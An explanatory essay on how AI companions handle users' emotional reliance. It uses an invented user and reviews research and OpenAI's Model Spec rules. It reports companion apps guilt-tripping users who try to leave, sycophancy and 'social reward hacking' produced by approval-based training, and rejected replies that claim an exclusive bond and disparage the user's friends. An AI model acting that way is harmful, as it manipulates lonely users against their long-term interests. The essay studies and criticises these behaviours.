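# How an AI companion should respond when a user comes to rely on it emotionally

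## Emotional reliance and three ways to respond to it

An AI companion is an AI system that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant. Most companions today are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text how to reply to what a person types or says. People confided in chatbots long before these models existed. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following a few simple rules. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, use this story to argue that people can respond socially to a program even if it isn't especially clever and doesn't pass for human.

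Whether an AI system counts as a companion depends on how the user treats it, and only loosely on how a company sells it. Replika, Nomi and Paradot are sold as companions and let users create a character with a personality and a look. General assistants such as ChatGPT cover a much wider range of tasks, but the two kinds overlap in use. Both give information and comfort, and both increasingly run on the same software, so *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions by their "relational purpose".

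Most people who use AI for companionship seem to use general-purpose assistants. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reanalysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who used text-based AI socially. In that survey, 74.9% named a general-purpose model as their companion and 19.7% named a dedicated app. On average, they spent about 5.5 hours a week with their companion. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, where 36.7% mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system and 1.6% mentioned one with Replika. Replika users have their own forum, which probably explains part of the gap. The paper also found that bonds that grew out of practical use (10.2%) were more common than bonds people had sought (6.5%), but the two groups make up only a sixth of the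 material, so the comparison is weak. Still, a rule that covered only apps sold as companions would miss most of the people in the survey.

Emotional reliance means turning to an AI regularly for comfort, closeness or reassurance, and it may be harmless or harmful. A fifth of the respondents in *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) had tried a companion platform, but trying one does not in itself amount to reliance. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but that the studies did not show attachment in the psychologist's sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. It is therefore safest to use "attachment" in its everyday sense of a fondness that brings a person back.

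### How reliance grows in ordinary use

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the process. It draws on interviews with 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a companion when they were between 18 and 25. The study recruited people because they had such a bond, so the interviews can show how one forms but not how often. A companion answers at any hour, and one woman whose friends lived in other cities said this spared her the anxiety of waiting for a reply. The relationship also takes little effort. One man said he did most of the talking and never really asked how his companion felt.

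Several participants gave the less obvious reason that they did not want to burden friends and family with their troubles. One said that after a chat she felt she had done her socialising for the day without bothering anybody. If this is common, pulling away from friends can feel considerate, and users may not notice it as a loss.

Memory gives a chatbot some of the features of a close relationship. Kirk and colleagues take three such features from social psychology: each party's behaviour affects the other (interdependence), neither could be swapped for someone else without changing the relationship (irreplaceability), and past exchanges shape later ones (continuity). A chatbot that starts afresh each time has little of any of these. One that stores what the user tells it gains continuity, and it becomes hard to replace because other chatbots lack that history. *A Responsive Present, a Shared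 Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, similarly finds that the sense of a two-way relationship rests on replies that answer what the user just said, a shared past, and the impression that somebody is there. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants used to tell his companion almost everything, but he stopped bringing it his family quarrels once its memory kept failing, because he would have had to explain everything again.

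A chatbot's warmth can also encourage reliance. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang, writing as head of model behaviour at OpenAI, points out that people get fond of cars and robot vacuums too. Unlike those, a chatbot can reply, recall what the user told it and mirror the user's tone, and it does not run out of patience. Common training methods probably add to this warmth. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. People often prefer agreement, so the model learns to seldom object to what users confide. Kirk and colleagues describe sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, as a by-product of training a model to maximise approval.

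It is hard to tell from conversations alone whether warm replies deepen reliance or lonely people seek out warm replies. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a chatbot partner that told its user how much it hurt to see them stuck, and suggests that such expressions of care may reinforce reliance. Another participant in the same study was sad to be venting to an AI but had no one else to talk to, so in that case the loneliness seems to have come first. Kirk and colleagues allow for both by describing a cycle in which poor human relationships strengthen attachment to the AI, which then crowds out human relationships further.

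Repetition turns reliance into habit. In the interviews for *Generative Confidants* (2026), 11 participants described using a chatbot more often as they came to trust it, and one said that after six months she started conversations more or less automatically, without much thought about the subject. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern under controlled conditions in *How AI Companionship Develops*. They asked 110 users of Replika or Character.AI, another companion service, to talk once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot that had no avatar or invented life story. Its instructions called it an AI companion and told it to listen, respond and keep its answers short, and it could draw on earlier sessions. Participants at first saw it quite differently from their own companions, but their ratings of the two began to converge from the third week. Their views of their existing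 companions predicted their views of the new chatbot, so they may have carried over a habit rather than formed a bond from scratch.

Reliance sometimes fades. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants started using a companion after a breakup and deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. Another lost interest once his exams were over. Others found it harder to stop. Seven of the 16 participants broke up with their companions, and five of those seven went back.

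### Maya

An invented case makes the choices easier to compare. Maya is 34, has moved to a new city, and talks to a companion every night. Over six months, these talks have grown from 20 minutes to two hours. In that time she has dropped a weekly dinner with her cousin, which she used to mention in the chats. One night she writes, "You're the only one I want to talk to."

Real users have described much the same thing. A 21-year-old in Chen and Hiniker's study texted her companion until she fell asleep, which she called a "nightly ritual", and said she stopped going on calls with her friends during that period. Another user started by chatting for around two hours and ended up chatting from waking until sleep.

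Maya's message and the facts around it are ambiguous. She may be declaring love, or saying that the new city is lonely and today was bad. The two hours may have replaced television. The dinners may have stopped because of the companion, or because she and her cousin fell out. The companion has only her words and whatever it has stored from earlier nights to go on.

### What it means for a companion to be aligned

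In AI research, alignment means getting a system to reliably do what it ought to do, which often means what its developers and users intend. For a companion, alignment can be defined more specifically as acting for the user's good, in a sense the user could recognise, and not for time spent on the app or the revenue of the operator (the company that runs the service). Maya herself has to be able to see a different life as better by her own standards; a developer's or psychologist's opinion that she would be better off is not enough. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses a similar test, describing acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection".

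Setting aside the operator's interests rules out much current practice. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested five of the most popular companion apps with a fixed script and recorded 276 "dark patterns", meaning interface designs that benefit the designer at the user's expense. The annotators disagreed about 23 of them. Three apps gave users a daily reward in the app's own currency for opening them. Three tracked the "relationship" in levels that unlocked new features. Characters spoke of a connection with the user very soon after the first exchange, and when a researcher wrote that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, most apps responded with expressions of sadness or pressure to justify the decision. These were short tests on new accounts, so they show how the apps work but not how months of use affect people.

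This kind of pressure can also arise in the middle of an ordinary conversation. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their companions often voiced needs of their own, which left the users feeling responsible for them. One companion constantly asked a woman to reassure it of her love. This did not give her what she wanted, because she had come for comfort and ended up providing it.

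Even if Maya's operator earned nothing from her second hour and had no wish to keep her, the right reply would still be unclear. She wants closeness tonight and will probably feel better for getting it, but in five years she may wish she had kept up with her cousin and made friends in the city. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that current training methods miss this difference because they treat what users prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them. According to the paper, preference ratings capture companionship and relief from loneliness well but hardly capture social withdrawal or dependence. The paper reviews existing findings and presents no new data. It also notes that long-term effects can be good where people use AI alongside other support.

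Kirk and colleagues call the worst version "social reward hacking". An AI does this when it uses social cues to shape what a user wants and perceives in a way that improves some short-term measure, such as conversation length or ratings, but harms the user's long-term well-being. A training process that rewards long conversations could produce this behavior even if nobody at the company intended it.

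Maya's own reflection can only partly settle the matter. Six months ago she might have been dismayed to hear that she would give up the dinners, though today she might call them a chore she is glad to be rid of. Kirk and colleagues stress that preferences shift within the relationship, so the companion has partly shaped her present opinion of it. Evidence about other users does not settle the matter either. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) notes that the consequences may appear only over extended use, which makes them hard to study. But fondness for a chatbot does not always involve a conflict, since on many nights the reply that comforts Maya is also the one she would approve of years later.

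### The three stances

A companion that means to serve its user well has three broad responses open to it.

In the serving stance, the companion gives the user the kind of closeness they ask for. It might tell Maya, "I'm so glad it's me. There's nowhere I'd rather be tonight. Tell me everything." The companion trusts what she says she wants and lets her manage the rest of her life. One reader who replied to Jang's post asked for this kind of trust, arguing that users are adults who know what they are taking part in. If Maya says goodnight after ten minutes, the companion says goodnight back and doesn't try to keep her talking.

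In the encouraging stance, the companion stays warm and also supports the user's relationships with other people and other sources of help. For example, it might say, "I'm glad these talks help, and I want to hear about your day. You haven't mentioned dinner with your cousin in a while. Do you miss it?" The companion asks this sincerely, so the user can say she doesn't miss it and the conversation continues.

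In the limiting stance, the companion withholds some kinds of intimacy, such as declarations of love or romantic roleplay. It might reply, "I'm happy to keep talking tonight, but I won't say the same back to you. I'm an AI, and saying it would promise something I can't give." Maya still gets her conversation, and the tone can be kind.

A companion can combine these stances, because each applies to a particular thing the user wants. The encouraging reply and the limiting reply would fit in a single message. A companion could also listen for the full two hours, as Maya asks, and decline only the romance. Jang says OpenAI aims for this sort of blend in ChatGPT, with a warm default personality that does not imply an inner life. A companion can also use different stances at different times. Maya has just written something that leaves her exposed, so it might only comfort her tonight and ask about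 her cousin later in the week.

The stances conflict only when they are applied to the same request at the same moment. If Maya wants the companion to say that she is the only one for it too, it can say so or hold back, but it can't do both. The encouraging stance can also become limiting in practice, even if the companion never tells Maya so, for example if it brings up the cousin every time she writes something affectionate.

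## Telling harmful reliance from ordinary attachment

The best reply to Maya depends partly on whether the nightly talks are harming her. Harmful reliance is emotional reliance that damages a person's relationships or well-being, or interferes with their obligations. By this definition, someone can be very fond of a companion and talk to it every day without relying on it harmfully. But most of the harm occurs outside the chat, where neither the companion nor its operator can observe it.

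### What a companion or its operator could notice

Four signs can come up in the conversations themselves. Exclusivity means the user treats the companion as the only one who can meet some need, and Maya's message is an example if she meant it literally. Withdrawal from people may show only in what the user stops mentioning. A companion with memory could notice that Maya no longer talks about the cousin, but it couldn't tell whether the dinners have stopped or she has just stopped mentioning them. A user may reveal neglected obligations by mentioning a missed shift or a sleepless night before work. The last sign is distress when the user loses access, as in an outage, or when an update changes how the companion talks.

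*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a patient who showed several of these signs. She was a 30-year-old software developer with a demanding job and a small child who was often ill, and she began using a chatbot to talk about her marriage. Over several months her use rose to several hours a day, often late at night. She spoke less to her husband, withdrew from other people and lost sleep, and eventually she believed that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's messages. Her symptoms faded over some weeks with medication, sleep, therapy and less chatbot use. Treuer and Incze do not claim that the chatbot caused the psychosis, and she was under plenty of other strain. In the early months she reported a better mood and a sense that something understood her, so if asked then, she would probably have said sincerely that the chatbot was helping.

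Distress at losing access is also hard to interpret. Some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users on a Reddit forum expressed grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens this reaction to withdrawal but acknowledges that it may not amount to a diagnosis. People also grieve when a friend moves abroad, and their grief doesn't show that the friendship was bad for them. An editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, separates the strength of a bond from a person's inability to adapt when the bond changes. It proposes, as a hypothesis to be tested, that this inability predicts lasting distress or trouble in daily life. The distinction seems right, but an operator could apply it only after taking something away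 from the user.

Hours of use are the easiest thing to measure, but they do not show on their own whether reliance is harmful. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance or a central role in managing distress. A housebound widower might talk to a companion for three hours and still ring his daughter every Sunday, while a student might talk for 40 minutes and miss an exam. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 404 people in which longer sessions were linked to loneliness through problematic use. That fits the idea that length matters mainly once use has become a problem, although a survey taken at one moment cannot show which came first.

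Users' own reports can also be incomplete. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% behaved in companionship-like ways in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The students may have underrated their involvement, or ordinary friendliness may have looked like companionship in the logs.

### The dispute over "attachment" and "addiction"

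Some researchers describe these signs in terms of addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". It analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 discussion boards, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. Many users wrote that the chatbot dominated their thoughts at the expense of other activities, and others wrote that they had tried to quit and failed. These are standard criteria for a behavioural addiction, a compulsion to do something rather than take a substance. But the posts come from people with a problem to describe, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

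However, *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound category at all. The review in Addictive Behaviors Reports that Dolan covers raises the same doubt about "attachment", and describes a wide spectrum of involvement instead. Attachment has a demanding meaning in psychology. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* explains that an attachment figure serves as both a safe haven in distress and a secure base. Maya's companion may well be a haven after a bad day, but it is much less clear whether it also gives her the confidence to go out and meet people in the new city.

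Research on problematic AI use is inconsistent in both its terms and its measurements. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that "dependence", "addiction" and "reliance" were often used interchangeably. One study treated dependency as a form of addiction, while another from the same year described dependence as generally milder. Almost all the studies were surveys, most looked at a single point in time, and more than half drew on students. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that some questionnaires may confuse emotional with functional dependence. A programmer who panics when a chatbot goes down before a deadline could score much like someone who panics because they miss talking to it.

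The editorial on irreplaceable AI describes a newer 15-item questionnaire that measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI as separate dimensions. The use of AI in place of human contact matters most when a companion chooses its reply, because a user who scores high only on closeness is someone who enjoys the company.

The label matters because, if Maya were addicted, she might be unable to stop even if she wanted to, which would strengthen the case for stepping in against her wishes. Current evidence does not justify assuming that a user is addicted just because she is attached.

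### How common heightened attachment is

OpenAI's October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning use, such as when a user shows potential signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This example is close to harmful reliance as defined here. By OpenAI's estimate, about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as do 0.03% of messages. Heightened attachment is a broader category than harmful reliance, so these figures don't measure how many people come to harm. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

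In the same post, OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 model responses and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether a response was desirable, not whether a user was over-reliant. The responses also covered psychosis and suicide, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for emotional reliance. Two raters who each rejected half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians did clearly better than chance, but they still disagreed about roughly one response in four. Even if an operator knew for certain that Maya was in trouble, experts might differ on what her companion should say.

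Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, its consumer service. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The study is mainly about disempowerment, meaning that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. It treats attachment and dependency as "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but are not harms in themselves.

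The figures that Anthropic highlights in its summary, 1 in 1,200 conversations for attachment and 1 in 2,500 for dependency, cover only the severe level. Milder cases were much more common:

| Level | Attachment | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Pleasant routines, but independent self-worth (about 1 in 150) | Habitual checking, or discomfort without the AI (about 1 in 150) |
| Moderate | "You understand me better than anyone" (about 1 in 450 to 500) | Difficulty functioning, and distress when the AI is unavailable (about 1 in 450 to 500) |
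| Severe | "I don't know who I am without you" (1 in 1,200) | "I can't get through my day without you" (1 in 2,500) |

Maya's message would probably count as moderate attachment, though the levels aren't sharply separated. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but a mild case rated as moderate would also meet that standard, and the table shows about three times as many mild cases as moderate ones.

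These rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted users and messages. Someone who opens a new chat every night could be counted seven times in Anthropic's week of data. Anthropic also rated each conversation separately, so it couldn't track a habit that grew over six months. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.15% of that, OpenAI's rate, is about 1.2 million people a week.

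The Anthropic study offers some evidence that attachment and harm go together. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, those with stronger attachment more often showed signs that disempowerment had happened, such as expressions of regret. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people in difficulty attach themselves to chatbots more quickly. Users also gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. Ratings fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on a message or judgement that was not really theirs, but users who had acted on false beliefs still approved. An operator that relied on ratings would therefore notice some harms late and miss others.

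### A taxonomy that separates reliance from harm

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (November 2026) codes what users do separately from the harms they experience, using lists drawn from two literature searches. The first search narrowed about 600 papers to 44 and produced 14 behaviours that may point to overreliance, such as claims of exclusivity or letting the AI judge whether one's feelings are justified. The second drew on 69 papers about harmful relationships, both between people and with AI, and produced 35 kinds of harm.

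Three to five coders read each of 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, and kept a code only if a majority agreed on it. The researchers had removed transcripts that consisted only of roleplay, since a character's declaration of love is weak evidence of what the person typing it feels. An adverse state counted as harm only if the conversation tied it to the AI, so telling the companion about a miserable week at work did not count.

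At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and at least one harm in 10.5%, or 12 people. The first figure is less alarming than it may seem, because the two most frequent behaviours were telling the AI about one's private life and treating it as a genuine companion, which is what these apps are for. The behaviours closest to the warning signs were rare. Five transcripts contained a claim of exclusivity, five a statement that the user had no need to talk to others, and one a compulsive return. Just five transcripts accounted for 60.7% of the user turns that received a code.

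The harm figure needs similar care. "Dependency" is one of the 35 harms and emotional dependence is one of the 14 behaviours, so the two lists will overlap somewhat whatever the users do. One example of harm is a user who had not realised how lonely they felt until they began talking to the chatbot. That realisation is painful, but it could also be the first step towards doing something about the loneliness. The transcripts also tend to be short. Of the 63 users with usable timestamps, half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less, which is far too short to show a habit forming.

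The researchers also tested whether openly available language models could detect the 14 behaviours automatically. For 12 of them, at least one version of the detector met the paper's standard. No version detected any case of the other two, compulsive return and having no need to talk to others, which are probably the closest on the list to loss of control and withdrawal from people. These were also the rarest behaviours, with six instances in total, so the failure may reflect the small sample more than the models. The tests used one positive example for every four negatives, whereas a claim of exclusivity appeared in only about one in 800 user turns, so the researchers warn against treating the results as estimates of precision in real use.

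### Why most automatic flags would be wrong

Suppose a service has a million users and 0.15% of them, OpenAI's figure, show heightened attachment. That is 1,500 people. Suppose also that the operator has a detector that flags 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). Both rates are generous assumptions for something so hard to define.

The detector flags 1,425 of the 1,500 and misses 75. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Of the 11,410 flags, only 12.5% are right, so about seven in eight are wrong. The general formula is:

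share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Catching more of the true cases would hardly help, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of unaffected users. Even if the detector found all 1,500 cases, only 13% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it would need a specificity of about 99.86%. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and it accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases. The detector in this example would also flag 1.14% of users, more than seven times the true share, so its raw flags would be a poor measure of prevalence.

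An operator can improve these odds by checking groups in which heightened attachment is more common. Among people who talk for hours every night to a companion they call their partner, for example, the rate might be one in ten, and 91% of the same detector's flags would then be right. Long hours of use are therefore some reason to look more closely.

A second piece of evidence also helps. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, 93% of the users flagged by both would be true cases. In practice, the mistakes will often coincide. For example, someone writing a love story with a chatbot may set off every detector for the same reason. A direct question is closer to independent evidence, so asking Maya whether she misses the dinners may tell her companion more than checking her old messages again.

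The ratio of wrong flags to right ones also limits how forceful an automatic response should be. At seven to one, a response does more good than harm only if it helps a person in trouble more than seven times as much as it hurts a person who is fine. A light question can meet that test, since someone who is fine can answer it in a few words. Locking the account or alerting a relative probably can't. Either would seriously burden 9,985 people for the sake of 1,425, some of whom might take the loss hardest. Since heightened attachment is not the same as harm, there are probably more than seven wrong flags for each person who is being harmed.

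*From Reliance to Overreliance* similarly argues that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify a high-stakes one. A light question may be far too little for someone in the condition of Treuer and Incze's patient, but a flag can also prompt a closer review, either by a person or using a longer history, before anyone takes drastic action. This review would require the operator to keep and analyse some of the most intimate things people write, and the paper warns that such records could be used for surveillance or to keep users engaged.

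Building a better detector of harmful reliance would require conversations from people who came to harm and from similar people who did not. Few researchers have access to either. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is working from court documents about alleged chatbot harms and from simulated conversations. The court documents can show how a relationship with a chatbot went wrong, but they leave out people who went through the same early stages and came to no harm. Without data on those people, researchers can't work out how many false alarms a warning sign would raise.

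## What developers tell their models to do

Maya's companion has to reply tonight, whether or not anyone can tell if the nightly talks are harming her. Its developer therefore has to decide in advance which replies are acceptable when the model has little information about a user's circumstances. OpenAI sets out rules for this in the Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. The 27 October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which covers ChatGPT and apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

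### Why users and developers cannot switch the rules off

OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher one. A guideline is easy to override. In OpenAI's example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. Users, developers and even OpenAI's own system messages cannot override a root rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company separated root from the system level in September 2025, to make clear which parts of the Spec nobody can override in a conversation. OpenAI added "Respect real-world ties" as a root section a month later.

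Neither users nor companies that build companion apps on an OpenAI model can lift the rule. It still applies if an adult user says she understands the risks and wants her companion to tell her she needs nobody else, or if a company instructs the model to play a jealous partner who criticizes the user's friends.

This section's place at root, the top level, is a little surprising. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such hard rules as mostly prohibitions, aimed at catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority. A user losing touch with a cousin doesn't fit any of these categories. In the Spec, OpenAI also says it prefers to place as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, partly to avoid being paternalistic, and uses root only where a rule seems necessary for the broad range of developers and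 users.

The section gives no reason why human ties meet that standard, but two seem plausible. A user's wish to drop the rule might come from the reliance it aims to prevent. And the operator of a companion app, who earns more when users stay longer, would have the strongest motive to switch it off.

### What the section forbids and allows

The central rule bars the model from any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire" for meaningful human contact. A user can lose one without losing the other. Someone who gets out of practice at handling disagreements may lose some capacity for friendship while still wanting friends, whereas someone who starts to find people tiresome after months of a chatbot's patience has lost some of the desire. The rule is more permissive than it may look, because it depends on how the relationship affects the user and doesn't ban friendship or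 romance as such. For the same reason, it is hard to apply when harmful reliance is hard to detect.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they are developing romantic feelings for the model and asks if that is okay. In the approved reply, the model says that closeness is natural after many meaningful conversations, and that the feelings are okay if they don't affect the user's real-life relationships or cause the user to withdraw from what matters in life. This condition is close to the definition of harmful reliance. The reply leaves the user to check whether it holds, so it can reassure someone with a full life but might make Maya think of the dinners.

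In the approved reply, the model doesn't return the user's feelings, but it also doesn't say that it can't. This is a very understated form of the limiting stance, and a hopeful user could take the reply's warmth as encouragement. The omission may be due to another guideline in the Spec, under which the model should not make confident claims either way about whether it is conscious, or raise the subject unprompted.

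In the reply that OpenAI rejects, the model says that it feels a special connection too, that the user means the world to it, and that it sees the user as others never could. The model claims a feeling, treats the bond as exclusive and disparages other people, all in one reply. OpenAI objects to both the mirrored emotion and the suggestion of exclusivity, so it's unclear whether an affectionate answer with no hint of exclusivity would be acceptable. This matters because many users might want to hear "I love you too" without hearing their friends disparaged.

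OpenAI asks for the encouraging stance more clearly in its example about friendship. A user feels like giving up on people and wonders about no longer talking to any of their friends. In the approved reply, the model sympathises and accepts that a short break can be fine, but warns that talking to nobody might eventually leave the user lonelier. It then asks whether they have told their friends how they feel, or could talk to someone else they trust. In the rejected reply, the model agrees that people let you down and suggests focusing on the connection the user already has with it.

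In the same section, OpenAI also tells the model to help users find their own way in the world and not to make decisions for them. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the model in the approved reply leaves the decision to the user and asks when the feelings began to change. In the rejected reply, it answers with a firm yes. That answer could lead the user to end a human relationship, but the reason OpenAI gives for rejecting it is that it answers the question for the user. By the same logic, the model shouldn't tell the user to stay. This limits the encouraging stance. A companion may ask Maya whether she misses her cousin, but it shouldn't decide for her that the dinners should resume.

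The remaining rule bars the model from escalating emotional closeness on its own initiative, through undue familiarity or flirtation. In the example, a user says they feel a little lonely tonight. In the rejected reply, the model says it wishes it could hold the user and that talking to them makes it so happy. In the approved reply, the model says it is sorry, offers to talk about what is on the user's mind or about something else, and asks what would help most. It doesn't mention friends or family. So OpenAI does not expect a reminder about human contact every time someone admits to being lonely, and a companion could spend an evening just listening without breaking the rule.

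The rule covers only what the model initiates, so it's unclear whether the model may agree when an adult asks for a romantic roleplay. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI tells the model to go along with requests for roleplay, and it makes honesty a user-level default, which a user or developer can explicitly override. Together, these passages suggest that the model may play a loving partner for an adult who asks, provided the relationship doesn't undermine the user's ties to other people. But OpenAI rejects a loving reply to the user with romantic feelings, who also raised the subject first. Perhaps the difference is that this user described real feelings and wasn't asking for a story. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, especially after six months of nightly talks.

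OpenAI's release notes summarise the section as discouraging language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, which is broader than its text supports. The section never mentions emotional reliance, and its answer about romantic feelings accepts a good deal of it. A model that followed the summary might discourage a fondness that the section would accept.

### Later versions of the Spec

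OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users under 18, which the company tightened in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the model should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that it also shouldn't call itself a friend. OpenAI presents these as stronger protections for minors, which suggests that its rules for adults are less strict.

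OpenAI made a larger revision on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has reorganised the document around underlying values, including human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Maya's companion would therefore have reason to mention the dinners out of care for her, but to leave the answer to her so that she chooses for herself.

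In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. He complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they are little help with hard cases. The older example of the user with romantic feelings has the same weakness. The revision may have changed the wording of individual rules, so the October 2025 text is better evidence of OpenAI's general approach than of the exact rules in force today.

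A published rule also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI uses to measure how far they fall short.

### Whether encouraging human contact is steering

The Spec also forbids the model to steer users, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI's examples of such steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. A separate root rule, "No other objectives", limits the model to goals that follow from its instructions. These rules seem to clash with the encouraging stance. If Maya wants to talk about her day and her companion asks about her cousin, the companion has raised something she didn't ask about and favoured one kind of life over another.

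One way to resolve the apparent contradiction is to read "of its own" literally. The aim of supporting human ties comes from the Spec, so it is OpenAI's aim, which the model is instructed to follow, and not the model's own. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously.

I doubt this would satisfy Maya, who would feel the same push no matter who wrote it down. A rule against agendas would also do little to protect users if a developer could get around it by writing the agenda into the rulebook.

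It is better to judge the companion by its methods. If it openly asks whether she misses the dinners, explains why it asked and accepts a no, it uses none of the methods on OpenAI's list. If it praises human company in every reply and ignores her reasons for finding people tiring, it is using selective emphasis. If it made itself a little duller each night after the first hour so that she would log off sooner, it would be manipulating her, even if going to bed earlier did her good.

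By this standard, the approved reply about giving up on friends is slightly one-sided. It reminds the user that friends may care even when they don't understand straight away. That is often true, but some friends are unkind, and the user may be right to drop them. The reply partly makes up for this by suggesting that the user talk to someone else they trust.

It also matters whose aim the encouragement serves. Maya used to mention the dinners in the chats, and if she spoke of them fondly, a companion that asks about them is reminding her of something she valued. It is much closer to having an agenda if it asks because people in general ought to see their relatives. Something Maya has said is a far better basis for a question than an assumption about everyone. The Spec does tell the model to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for things like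 kindness and self-actualisation, but these assumptions must never override instructions.

The October 2026 revision partly supports this reading. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think more deliberately. The model can raise such considerations and help the user reflect, but it must not act on a guess about the user's eventual choice as if the user had already made it. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. In Maya's case, the companion could point out that she hasn't mentioned the dinners lately, but it couldn't proceed as if she had already agreed that she wants them back.

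The October 2025 text adds a limit on what a model may do, again with an example about human relationships. A model can suggest how a user might approach a peer after a difficulty between them, but it must never message the peer itself.

A harder conflict arises if Maya answers, "Stop asking about my cousin." The model should normally follow a user's instruction, but the duty to support her connection to the wider world is a root rule, which she can't override. If that duty requires active encouragement, the companion would have to keep asking against her wishes. That would be tiresome and hard to reconcile with the Spec's instruction to respect a user's final decisions.

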